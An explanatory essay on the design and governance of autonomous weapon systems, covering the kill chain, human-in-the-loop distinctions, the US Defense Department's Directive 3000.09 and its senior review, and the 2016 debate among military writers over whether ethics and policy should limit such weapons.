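# Should present policy, ethics and software limit the design of future autonomous weapons? The debate within the military profession

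## What autonomy changes in the design and use of weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have fielded a handful of them since the late 1970s, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles or to hunt for submarines and radars. Better sensors and software now make many more possible, and officers, war-college teachers and defence officials disagree about how to design them. Some argue that designers who start from today's rules, moral assumptions and software will never find out what is possible, and that less scrupulous rivals will. Others want human control and the laws of war built into the design from the start. Most of the published argument is American and concerns American weapons and rules.

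### Autonomy by function

The word "autonomous" describes individual tasks better than whole machines. An attack is a sequence of tasks, which soldiers call the kill chain: detecting an object, tracking it, identifying it, selecting it as a target, timing the shot and guiding the munition. Engineers can automate any one of these and leave the rest to people. They can also automate work that has little to do with killing. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) lists mobility, intelligence and the monitoring of a machine's own condition among the functions that weapons already performed for themselves. A drone that lands itself but fires only on command is autonomous in one function and manual in another. Adam Cook, writing as a US Air Force lawyer in *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), describes the dispute as being about finding, selecting and engaging targets,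 and above all about selecting them.

American policy classifies weapons as semi-autonomous or autonomous by what the human does, as the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, explains in its *Defense Primer* (2026). A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person picks the target and the weapon only chases it, however advanced its seeker. It is autonomous if it picks the target itself after a person switches it on, even if its software is a crude filter from the 1970s.

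A common shorthand places the person in, on or out of the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. For example, a pilot firing the AIM-9 heat-seeking missile, first used in combat in 1958, chooses an aircraft and fires, and the missile homes on the heat. Nobody steers it after launch, so "in the loop" refers mainly to the choice of target rather than to control during the flight. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An example is the Close-In Weapon System, a radar-directed gun on warships that acquires and fires on anything matching a preset threat profile. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the engagement once the weapon is active. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles over an area for up to two and a half hours, searches for radars that match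 its criteria, and dives into one.

Out-of-the-loop weapons include more than loitering weapons like Harpy, which Cook believed were the only ones anyone had developed. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. Once its crew had anchored and activated it, CAPTOR used sonar to identify hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them without human supervision.

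Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on the size of the area it searches. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, scatters 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition selects its own vehicle. The Pentagon classifies the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group. One bomb covers an area of at most about 1,500 by 500 feet. A later design, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), would have searched 62 square miles for missile launchers that nobody had yet located. Both designs leave the final choice of target to software, but LOCAAS would have searched an area about 2,300 times as large, and people would have known far less about what was there.

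### What changes in the design

An aircraft with no crew on board can be designed without a cockpit and without allowing for crew fatigue. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, put the fatigue limit at a nominal 12 hours. Remote control is enough to remove the crew from the aircraft and needs very little autonomy, but it mostly moves them to a control station on the ground. The board's task force found that demand for drone patrols had grown from an expected 20 at a time to 85, around the clock, and that 170 people might be supporting a single patrol. Handing functions to software reduces the crew, and it also changes several other parts of the design.

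A weapon that waits for a person's approval needs a data link, which requires a radio, an antenna, bandwidth and some protection against jamming. One that can finish an attack alone can do without the link or carry on after losing it. This is why some drones in Ukraine are designed to stay on their target under jamming. Pentagon leaders worried that LOCAAS might hit the wrong thing, and their worry grew with the size of the search area and the length of the search. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but as CNAS recounts, it would also have raised the price and given an enemy something new to attack. LOCAAS passed its tests but never entered service.

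Autonomy also changes the control station. If the aircraft flies itself and one person supervises several at once, the screens have to show the overall situation instead of a cockpit view. In 2012 most American drones had closed control systems owned by the manufacturer, so the government had to go back to the same company for every improvement. The Defense Science Board wanted the autonomy software to be separate from the vehicle and owned by the government, with published interfaces so that others could upgrade it.

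If each weapon needs its own operator and communications channel, a force cannot usefully launch more weapons than it has operators and channels. Autonomy that removes this limit makes it sensible to buy many cheap weapons instead of a few expensive ones. CNAS expects swarms of small, low-cost munitions that share target information and coordinate their strikes after launch.

Some of the money saved on crews goes into testing, because without an operator to notice and correct odd behaviour, testers have to find it beforehand. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) judged the Pentagon's testing methods inadequate for software that learns, because such software changes with experience and may have no single correct answer to check against. It proposed running thousands of simulated cases, comparing a sample of them with live trials, and continuing to test for as long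 as the weapon is in service. Current US policy requires a weapon to be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

### What changes in use

A commander using a semi-autonomous weapon looks at a target and decides to fire, while a commander using an autonomous one decides to activate it and may not yet know of a particular target. Human judgment therefore comes earlier and is more general. In a note on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) says that under the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The standard does not require manual control of each shot.

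A commander who cannot name the target can still limit the kind of target, the area and the time. American autonomous weapons have had all three limits: the software compares sensor data with a library of approved targets and attacks nothing outside it, and the crew sets the search area and duration. Cook's proposed test of "meaningful human control", the stricter standard that many states and campaigners want, uses nearly the same criteria: time, geography and what he calls discernment.

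The area a weapon must search grows with time because targets move. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s flew to a ship's expected position and, if it found nothing there, searched everywhere the ship could have reached since launch. That area grows with the square of the elapsed time, so doubling the delay quadruples the area and makes it more likely to contain a neutral ship. The commander's knowledge becomes outdated at the same rate. A two-hour limit therefore delegates much more authority to a weapon than a ten-minute limit, even with the same permitted area and target library.

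One reason a commander might accept autonomy in a weapon is speed. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 km away, flying straight at the ship at 700 metres per second. The missile would arrive in 25,000 ÷ 700, or about 36 seconds. If the ship must hit it at least 5 km out, the interceptor has to reach it within about 29 seconds of detection. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, so it must launch by about the 24th second. If the radar takes 6 seconds to establish a reliable track, a person has about 18 seconds to identify the object and approve the shot. That may be enough for one missile, but if six arrive together, it leaves about three seconds for each.

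Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, and Aegis, its naval counterpart, have automatic modes for this kind of raid. But the calculation concerns defence against fast weapons, and it is easily misapplied to other tasks. An attack on a parked launcher does not have to be decided in 36 seconds, so the case for autonomy there rests on jammed or missing communications. In defence, a supervisor who has no time to approve six shots has hardly more time to veto them, so a human on the loop can end up effectively out of the loop without anyone changing a setting. For this reason, Cook reports, the campaign group Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with very limited supervision as fully autonomous.

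### Human and machine as one system

In its two studies, the Defense Science Board tried to get the Pentagon to design for this problem. Before 2012 the armed services had spent heavily on scales of "levels of autonomy", running from remote control to full independence, and had used them as roadmaps for development. The board advised dropping them. Its task force argued that no single level describes a drone on a mission, because software handles some tasks while people handle others, and the mix changes between takeoff, search and attack. Worse, it said, a roadmap of levels draws engineers' attention to the machine and away from the people who have to work with it.

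Instead of levels of autonomy, the task force proposed that designers write down whether the human or the computer does each mental task, how that split changes over the mission, and how it differs between a vehicle operator and a mission commander. Designers should also state the trade-offs they are making. For example, an algorithm tuned for the expected situation performs better in that situation but worse when something surprising happens. If designers have not planned for surprises, the services end up paying extra people to handle them.

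The task force added that no machine is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier is. This is a fair correction to science fiction, but it does little to settle the dispute, because it is true of any machine whose limits a person set in advance, including Harpy. It leaves open how much a person must do after setting those limits.

By 2016 the Defense Science Board's main concern was trust, meaning whether operators could tell during a mission that a machine was still working within the conditions its designers had planned for. It warned of a well-documented failure in which a person busy with something else must suddenly take over from automation and cannot diagnose the problem in time. Having a supervisor is not enough unless the machine's design lets that person see what it is doing, warns them when it is nearing its limits, and gives them a way to intervene in the seconds available.

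The 2016 study also presents a less familiar idea, that supervision can get more out of a weapon as well as restrain it. A human in the loop would confirm planned actions and block those outside the machine's designed constraints. A human on the loop could also *allow* actions outside those constraints, to take advantage of an unexpected opportunity. Only humans would keep the right to change the mission's parameters or the rules of engagement.

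Both panels worked largely from briefings, existing research and site visits, so their conclusions are expert judgment, not experimental results. Their members wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy and adopt it faster, but they also wanted the human's role defined early in the design and in a way that could change later, which is harder than settling it once.

### Limits on design and limits on use

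A design limit restricts the capabilities engineers give a weapon, while a use limit restricts how forces may employ it. CAPTOR had a design limit because its software ignored surface ships and no captain could order it to do otherwise. An order to keep Patriot under human control while friendly aircraft are nearby is a use limit. Regan Ho, writing in 2021 for The Forge, an Australian Defence Department website, argues for a use limit under which forces would employ autonomous weapons only where a human can always exercise meaningful control.

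A commander can lift a limit on use in a minute, while removing a design limit may take years and a new contract. Supporters of design limits see this as an advantage, since a hurried officer or a later government cannot easily remove them, while opponents see it as a drawback.

Three different things can supply the limit, and people in the debate often run them together.

**Policy** is what officials permit. The main American example is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's rule on autonomy in weapons. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to design and development as well as use. Policy can change fast. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a January 2026 order from the defence secretary implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints on AI.

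**Ethics and law** concern what is right or lawful, whatever officials currently permit. The two most important duties in the law of war are distinction, which means attacking only military targets, and proportionality, which means not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. Before fielding a new weapon, a state must also conduct a weapons review to check that its forces can use it lawfully. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets out this duty. The United States never ratified that treaty, but Cook notes that lawyers widely regard the review as binding on every state.

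These duties are much harder to meet in some places than in others. Distinction was easy for CAPTOR because there are no civilians in deep water. In a town where fighters wear no uniform, the same duty may require judging what a person intends. Proportionality is even harder to hand over to a machine, since the military gain depends on the commander's plan, which a sensor cannot observe. Ethical objections can also go further than the law. Ho worries that neither the programmer, the commander, nor the machine could satisfactorily answer for an unlawful killing.

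**Current programming** is what today's software can do. In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that automatic targeting got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and bad weather, and its researchers concluded that humans had to remain the arbiters of targeting decisions. That was a sound reading of the software of 2017, but not necessarily a sound limit on a weapon whose design began that year, because a weapon can outlast its original software. Patriot and Aegis entered service in the 1980s and are still in use, with software their first designers could not have written. In 2016 the Defense Science Board put scene understanding and general-purpose reasoning in the most distant column of its forecast, as things that "may be available long term". Ten years later, commercial AI models do both, though their commercial success is no evidence that they can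 do so in smoke, under jamming, or against an enemy working to deceive them. Even so, a designer who had treated the limits of 2016 software as permanent would have been wrong within a fraction of one weapon's service life.

Designing a weapon to accept better software later raises its cost now. The Defense Science Board observed that programmes with tightly constrained designs tend to succeed, though the weapon may be less useful and become outdated sooner. Programmes with fluid requirements tend to cost more and fail more often. The Board called a weapon built for both complete human control and complete autonomy an extreme and costly outcome. Separating the software from the vehicle helps only partly, because new software in an old airframe still has to work with sensors, processors and a radio chosen years before.

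## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, 2012 to 2025

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, led the group that drafted it. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon a few months earlier to use autonomy more aggressively. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a rewritten version of the directive in January 2023.

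The directive covers weapons from design to use, whether they destroy a target or only jam it. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, and mines, so CAPTOR would presumably have fallen outside it. It binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the CIA, which has taken an active part in using armed drones, is not subject to it.

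### What designers must build in

Both versions begin by requiring designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, no single level suits every case, and the right one can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

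Human Rights Watch complains that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. The complaint about who decides is only partly fair. For weapons that go to senior review, the reviewers decide, because they have to verify that the design allows the appropriate level of judgment. For all other weapons, ordinary procurement officials decide, and the directive gives them little guidance.

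The directive's testing rules are meant to prevent "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also look for emergent behaviour, the unplanned behaviour that can appear when complicated software operates in complicated surroundings. If engineers later change the weapon, testers must check that the change has not weakened its safety features.

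The 2012 directive required these measures to "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. Scharre's clause-by-clause commentary on the new text, *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no finite set of tests can guarantee how software will behave against someone trying to fool it. The 2023 version adds that minimising failures means reducing them to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. It gives no figure for "acceptable", but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

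Human Rights Watch also feared that the 2023 definition of an unintended engagement no longer covered accidental harm to civilians near a legitimate target. This seems to be a misreading. The Department of Defense dropped the phrase "resulting in damage" but kept the words about unacceptable collateral damage.

The directive also requires designers to build in limits. Under the 2012 text, a weapon had to finish its engagements within a time consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. The 2023 version adds geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. Neither version gives a number, so ten minutes over open sea and two hours over a city district would both count as limits, provided that the commander intended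 them and the weapon kept to them.

Finally, trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off. In 2023 the department added a requirement that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technology and its data. Scharre connects this addition to deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. Deep learning software learns patterns from examples, and it is often hard to trace how it reaches a result.

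### When the link fails

One clause of the 2012 directive covered semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms or integrated with them. It required designers to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", these weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

Suppose an operator marks a truck as a target and jamming then cuts the link to the drone. The directive would allow the drone to hit that truck, because a person had chosen it, but not to seek a different one.

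However, the clause was part of a list of conditions for skipping senior review. Under the directive's next paragraph, weapons that fell outside the list needed approval from three senior officials, so drones that find their own targets after losing the link required permission but were not outlawed. On its own the clause does look like a prohibition, and in 2016 officers argued in print over whether the directive amounted to a ban.

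The 2023 version omits the clause, removing an explicit instruction to engineers to plan for a broken link. Semi-autonomous weapons are now exempt from the review only if they have no mode meant to work autonomously. A drone that starts choosing targets when its link drops has such a mode, so it needs approval. The directive still requires a weapon that cannot finish within its limits to stop or get more input from an operator. A drone with no link cannot get that input, so it must stop.

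### The senior review

Most weapons never reach the senior review. The 2023 version contains a flow chart for working out which ones do, and it amounts to these steps:

1. If an earlier approval already covers the weapon, or if it will only ever work as a semi-autonomous weapon, it skips the review.
2. It also skips the review if it defends a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers. An operator must supervise it, and it may target only equipment, not people.
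3. The same goes for a supervised weapon that defends a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle or vessel, again only against equipment.
4. A weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming, is exempt too.
5. Any other autonomous weapon needs three approvals before formal development: from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
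6. Before fielding it needs three more. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman decide again, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief.

Exempt weapons still go through the normal procurement, testing and legal checks. Under the 2012 directive, the same three officials gave both sets of approvals, and one of them was the chairman of the Joint Chiefs rather than his deputy.

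The first approval comes fairly late in a weapon's design, just before formal development. That stage begins at "Milestone B" for a major programme, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product, and after the preliminary design review for smaller ones. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, stressed in January 2023 that the directive does not cover the earlier science and technology phase. The trade publication Breaking Defense describes this phase as laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. A team can therefore build an experimental weapon that chooses its own targets, and test it on a range, before the senior officials have to approve it.

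At the first review, the officials look mainly at the design and plans. They check that the weapon leaves room for human judgment, that it stays within its limits of time and area, and that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also want to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they check that the weapon has been tested realistically, its operators are trained, the legal review is finished, and engineers have proved they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended.

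The deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2012 version, the three reviewers had to request a waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Since 2023, any one of the four officials involved can request one, and the directive no longer excludes the legal review. However, another paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews when they buy or modify these weapons, and the waiver does not cover that paragraph or the basic rules on human judgment, testing, time and area. A weapon granted a waiver must still formally satisfy all of these requirements, but the senior officials need not have checked that it does.

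### Three weapons and the review

A crewed warship's defensive gun, such as the Close-In Weapon System, is an autonomous weapon system when it works in automatic mode under a sailor's supervision. Both versions of the directive exempt it from senior review because it defends a crewed ship against fast attacks and targets only equipment. It would need that review if the navy removed the sailor's ability to stop it or added software for targeting people.

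Scharre explains that moving the gun to a ship with no crew would have required senior approval under the 2012 version but does not under the 2023 version. The newer version also exempts a weapon that defends a base while supervised remotely over a network, so there may be nobody nearby to shut it down by hand. Breaking Defense infers that such a weapon may keep firing after the network fails and its supervisor can no longer see anything. That reading is plausible, but the text does not settle the point, because the exemption requires supervision. The glossary defines this as a design that lets operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which an operator cannot do with a blank screen.

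A drone that homes on a vehicle chosen by a person is semi-autonomous, so it does not need the review. The person may also choose a group of vehicles, but until 2023 nobody had defined how specific the group had to be. Scharre considers the new definition the most significant clarification in the document. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. Without that distinction, a manufacturer could have called a drone that hunts for every tank of a certain type semi-autonomous by arguing that a person had chosen the type.

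Some weapons in this category lock on to their target only after launch. They qualify as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the weapon. If a crew fires the same missile at a target's hour-old position, the seeker may detect something nobody chose.

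The third weapon is a drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles and selects which to attack on its own. No exemption covers it, so it needs approval before development and again before fielding. If all the officials agree, the military may field it. A drone that searches for people could be approved in the same way.

Even this drone may be able to avoid the review. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles depends heavily on the word "defending". Deep in enemy territory, almost any attack could pass as defence of the vehicle. Scharre also noticed that this exemption does not require the weapon to be for local defence against fast or massed attacks, as the exemption for crewed ships and bases does. A supervised drone that escorts robotic trucks and destroys tanks it meets on the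 way could arguably qualify, and limiting its targets to "equipment" would not protect the tank crews.

### The 2023 revision and what it prohibits

The other changes of 2023 are mostly procedural. A service that substantially alters an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets must submit it for a new review. Officials who believe a weapon is exempt must now record that decision. Previously, according to Scharre, the procurement process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed review, and it was unclear whom to ask. A new working group advises programme offices and prepares cases for the senior officials. The directive also now incorporates the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

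Most specialists saw the updated directive as a clarification. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) found clearer governance but no substantial change of policy. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the longer text was really meant to give programme managers a green light by setting out the criteria they had to meet. Mary Wareham, a coordinator of the campaign against killer robots, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint".

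The drafters removed the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon system. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that this changes the definition, while Scharre holds that its core is the same. The directive's text supports Scharre's reading, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

Horowitz told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit developing any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. A year later he explained the reasoning in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), published as *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). People outside the department had suspected it of building killer robots in the basement, and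 some officials inside believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons with certain characteristics, or even all of them. Horowitz said that the directive only adds a further review by senior leaders for weapons outside the exempt categories.

The confusion dates from the directive's first version, which made senior approval a regular route to a lethal autonomous weapon and included a waiver to bypass that approval. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) instead described the directive as allowing only non-lethal full autonomy unless senior officials waived the policy. It also said the directive required a human "in the loop" for lethal decisions, a phrase that does not appear in the text.

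Horowitz was right that the directive puts no category of weapon off limits, but it does rule out some properties. A designer may not offer a weapon with no limits of time or area, or one whose operators cannot understand its controls, and the waiver does not lift those rules. Reviewers can also refuse any individual weapon. The design limits are broad enough that a competent team could probably meet them with almost any kind of weapon.

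### The review record

In 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had not yet had to put any weapon through the senior review, Breaking Defense reported. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete process. But when campaigners asked at a January 2023 briefing whether any weapon had been through the review, an official replied that he could not comment on individual systems.

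Breaking Defense suggested two explanations for the 2019 statement: no proposed weapon had combined the features that trigger a review, or officials had waived the review for those that did. The first fits what Horowitz said about early research, since the most advanced autonomous programmes were still experiments in 2023 and had not reached the stage where the review applies. The second is possible, but three of the department's most senior officials would have had to request each waiver together.

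Scharre's account of the procurement process suggests that a weapon requiring review could have gone through without it if nobody had to ask whether review was needed. Programme managers may also have avoided autonomous designs because they wanted to escape the review or thought the directive banned such weapons. Immature technology seems the simplest explanation for the early years, but the public record does not rule out the others.

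According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons.

Congress has responded with reporting requirements. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, the secretary of defence must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. The following year's act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

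*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as reproduced in the AI-policy database AGORA, requires the secretary to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver under the directive. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. The requirement also applies to any later directive that replaces this one.

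The law does not let Congress block a waiver, and the weapon could already be in use by the time a notice arrives. The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary may add a classified annex. All these documents go to congressional committees, so outsiders may not learn whether a weapon has passed the review.

### Safety, trust and the cost of asking

Such reviews are often defended on ethical grounds, but Brian Hall defended them on military grounds in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017). Hall, a retired Air Force colonel, analysed autonomy programmes for the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers. He argued that troops will not use a weapon they do not trust to do what it should when it should, so an unsafe weapon has little military value however advanced it is.

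Autonomy makes that trust harder to establish. Hall observed that as systems become more complex, they carry more operational risk, and operators find it harder to predict how the systems will perform against an enemy who adapts. Machines are also easier to deceive than people in some ways, because they lack the common sense and general frame of reference a person would use to notice faulty data.

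Hall therefore wanted safety work to begin before development, through procedures that the Pentagon already used for other weapons. The organisation proposing a weapon first identifies what autonomy the weapon needs and decides whether the hazards outweigh the benefits. Officials check the planned use against policy and law. Engineers then set measurable safety thresholds, and a weapon that fails to meet one can lose its official backing or go back for redesign.

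This sequence is sensible, but the article describes procedure and gives no example of a review catching a dangerous fault. The thresholds that Hall would make mandatory cover protection of friendly personnel from hostile action, the weapon's own survival, and its ability to exchange data with other military systems. None of them directly measures how often the weapon attacks the wrong target, which is the failure the directive is meant to prevent.

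Hall wanted the Pentagon to review its guidance as technology advanced over the next five years. He warned that potential adversaries might accept fewer constraints, and that without such a review the Pentagon risked giving them an advantage, leaving safeguards inadequate, or both. The 2023 revision came a little after that period ended. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. But Hall also insisted that policy and strategy should drive technology, rather than be driven by attractive new technology. That puts him among those who want limits in the design from the start, provided that somebody keeps them up to date.

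The main objection to the review is that it can deter designers without banning anything. A programme manager can skip the review by proposing a drone that attacks only what an operator has chosen. A drone that finds its own targets needs six approvals from four senior officials, and a substantial change to its software may require a new review. Even a manager who expects approval may decide that the better weapon is not worth the delay.

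Horowitz gave this argument some support, though he was defending the policy. In the CSIS interview he said that getting so many senior people to approve a weapon twice was "a huge bureaucratic lift", and took that as proof of how seriously the department treats safety. His remark that some insiders thought autonomous weapons were forbidden is stronger evidence, because people who believe there is a ban will act as if there is one, whatever the directive allows.

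The effect may not have been large. Engineers could experiment freely before formal development, so the review did not stop them from finding out what was possible. Pentagon leaders were already reluctant about autonomous weapons before the directive, as their worries about LOCAAS show. The 2023 revision also reduced the burden on managers by specifying where to go and what they would have to prove.

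By January 2024 the department was planning to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months under its Replicator programme. The plan shows that the department wanted autonomous systems, but not necessarily weapons that choose their own targets.

The best evidence that the review deters autonomous designs would be a list of those that teams dropped, or made semi-autonomous, to avoid it. The new reports to Congress are unlikely to include such a list, because they cover approvals, deployments and waivers, and a design that nobody submitted would not appear there.

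## The 2016 dispute over whether ethics hold back autonomous weapons

In August 2016 *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine about national security, published three essays on whether the United States was handicapping itself by limiting autonomous weapons. On 10 August, *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics* (Brecher, Niemi and Hill, 2016) warned that legal and ethical limits could leave American forces at a decisive disadvantage. Brecher was a retired army colonel, Niemi was a serving one, and Hill was a professor at the US Army War College who wrote again about the design of such weapons later that year. On 16 August an army strategist replied that Brecher, Niemi and Hill had misread the policy and undervalued the ethics. On 25 August an army reservist asked whether the new weapons would make it easier for governments to use force abroad.

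### The argument for building them first

The three authors had in mind an attack on a country whose defences keep foreign forces at a distance. Robots would go in first, in teams with other robots and with people, and crewed units would follow once it was reasonably safe. To succeed, the attack would need robots that could kill without a human in the loop.

One reason was speed. A machine that needs no human approval decides sooner, and a worse weapon can beat a better one by acting while the enemy is still deciding, an idea borrowed from the air-combat theorist John Boyd. Another reason was the expectation that enemies would disrupt the communications networks on which human control depends.

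They also expected rivals to have fewer scruples. They quoted Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, who hypothesised that authoritarian governments do not trust people and "will naturally gravitate toward totally automated solutions". Work cited Soviet planners, who had conceived a completely automatic system for finding and striking distant targets. The authors argued that if Russia and China were going the same way, the United States had to keep ahead of them. It should revise Directive 3000.09, acquire a working force of autonomous weapons, and refuse any treaty that banned such weapons outright.

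The argument from speed is weaker than they wanted. They counted any human intervention as "human control", even if the person only approved the release of a weapon. By that definition, a ship's gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches is presumably under human control too, yet it is hardly slower than a gun with no sailor. For the attack they described, the risk of losing communications is the stronger argument, and the drone war in Ukraine has since shown that they were right to worry about jamming.

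Their proposals were also more cautious than their tone. They mocked "self-imposed and self-important" constraints in the opening paragraph, but later asked for nearly all of them. Forces would still have to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Software would have to tell targets apart well enough to give reasonable protection to civilians and friendly troops. Humans would keep control at the time, place and level of command that suited the operation, which is very close to the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

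They even listed some of the dangers. An arms race would make the weapons more complicated, and people would then be more likely to lose control of them. They cited the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", failures to be expected in very complex systems. And because robots put few of a country's own soldiers at risk, leaders might intervene abroad too readily, a temptation they called the "Jupiter Complex". They therefore differed from supporters of the directive mainly in wanting the weapons in service soon and wanting no ban.

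### The two replies

Brecher and colleagues had described the directive as restricting full autonomy to non-lethal force. Schieman (2016), in *Killer Robots*, began by correctly replying that senior officials could also approve lethal autonomous weapons, which removes much of the original complaint.

He then defended the laws of war. If military force is only a matter of power, he argued, nothing separates the US military from a corrupt government's army or a criminal gang, and its professional ethic has no basis. Similarly, he said, keeping pace with dictatorships would not justify giving up democracy, even if they were better at developing weapons, which he doubted.

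This answers the essay's rhetoric about self-interest well but its proposals less well, since Brecher and colleagues had kept the law of war in place. It also leaves open whether a weapon that obeys the law may choose its own targets. Schieman did not object to weapons that do so, provided the Pentagon developed them deliberately and reviewed them.

He thought that fear of an enemy's new weapon usually exceeds the danger. He saw nuclear weapons as the notable exception and a reason for caution. It was also not obvious to him that fully autonomous weapons would outperform semi-autonomous or supervised ones in the foreseeable future. He argued that an enemy could corrupt an autonomous machine by hacking or electronic attack, that software was poor at acting on a commander's intent, and that forces would need to move between degrees of autonomy as the mission required. The risk of electronic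 attack limits the case for autonomy under jamming, because a drone that no longer needs its radio may still depend on sensors that an enemy can blind or fool.

According to Schieman, the real obstacles for the United States were slow procurement and a shortage of ideas about how to use the technology. He cited the Defense Science Board's 2016 call to adopt autonomy faster, but named no weapon that procurement had delayed. The abandoned LOCAAS munition does not clearly support either side, because the Pentagon leaders who doubted it had a moral reservation of sorts, but no directive or treaty had imposed it on them.

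Hurst (2016), in *Intervention and the Looming Choices of Autonomous Warfighting*, was more interested in what the winner of the race would do than in who would win it. The US government had just disclosed 473 counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities between January 2009 and the end of 2015, and recorded no American pilot deaths in them. Hurst asked whether, if drones had made it easier for politicians to use force, machines that needed even less human support would also make foreign intervention easier.

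He expected solar power, wave power and better object recognition to let robots stay out for months. Robot patrol boats could escort merchant ships past pirates, with one naval vessel supervising them all. Mines could lie dormant near an enemy's harbours, recharge from the currents, identify passing ships and fire torpedoes at them. Sentry guns and automatic interceptors could replace many of the soldiers who guard a base. Longer range would remove the need for an airfield near the target and let a government deny its involvement more plausibly.

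Hurst called these weapons semi-autonomous, but his mines, like CAPTOR, would be autonomous. His main safeguard was to draw boxes on a map inside which the machine would treat everyone as friendly or everyone as hostile. That might work in an empty stretch of sea, but in a town the duty of distinguishing combatants from civilians would fall to whoever drew the box.

He thought that whether governments would intervene more often depended on the opponent. The United States had carried out punitive strikes in Afghanistan, Libya, Iraq, Serbia and Sudan without foreign permission, but never against Russia or China. The states most at risk were those too weak to hit back. Any advantage over stronger states would be brief, because they would copy the weapon or counter it. More than 80 countries had started developing drones after seeing the American ones succeed.

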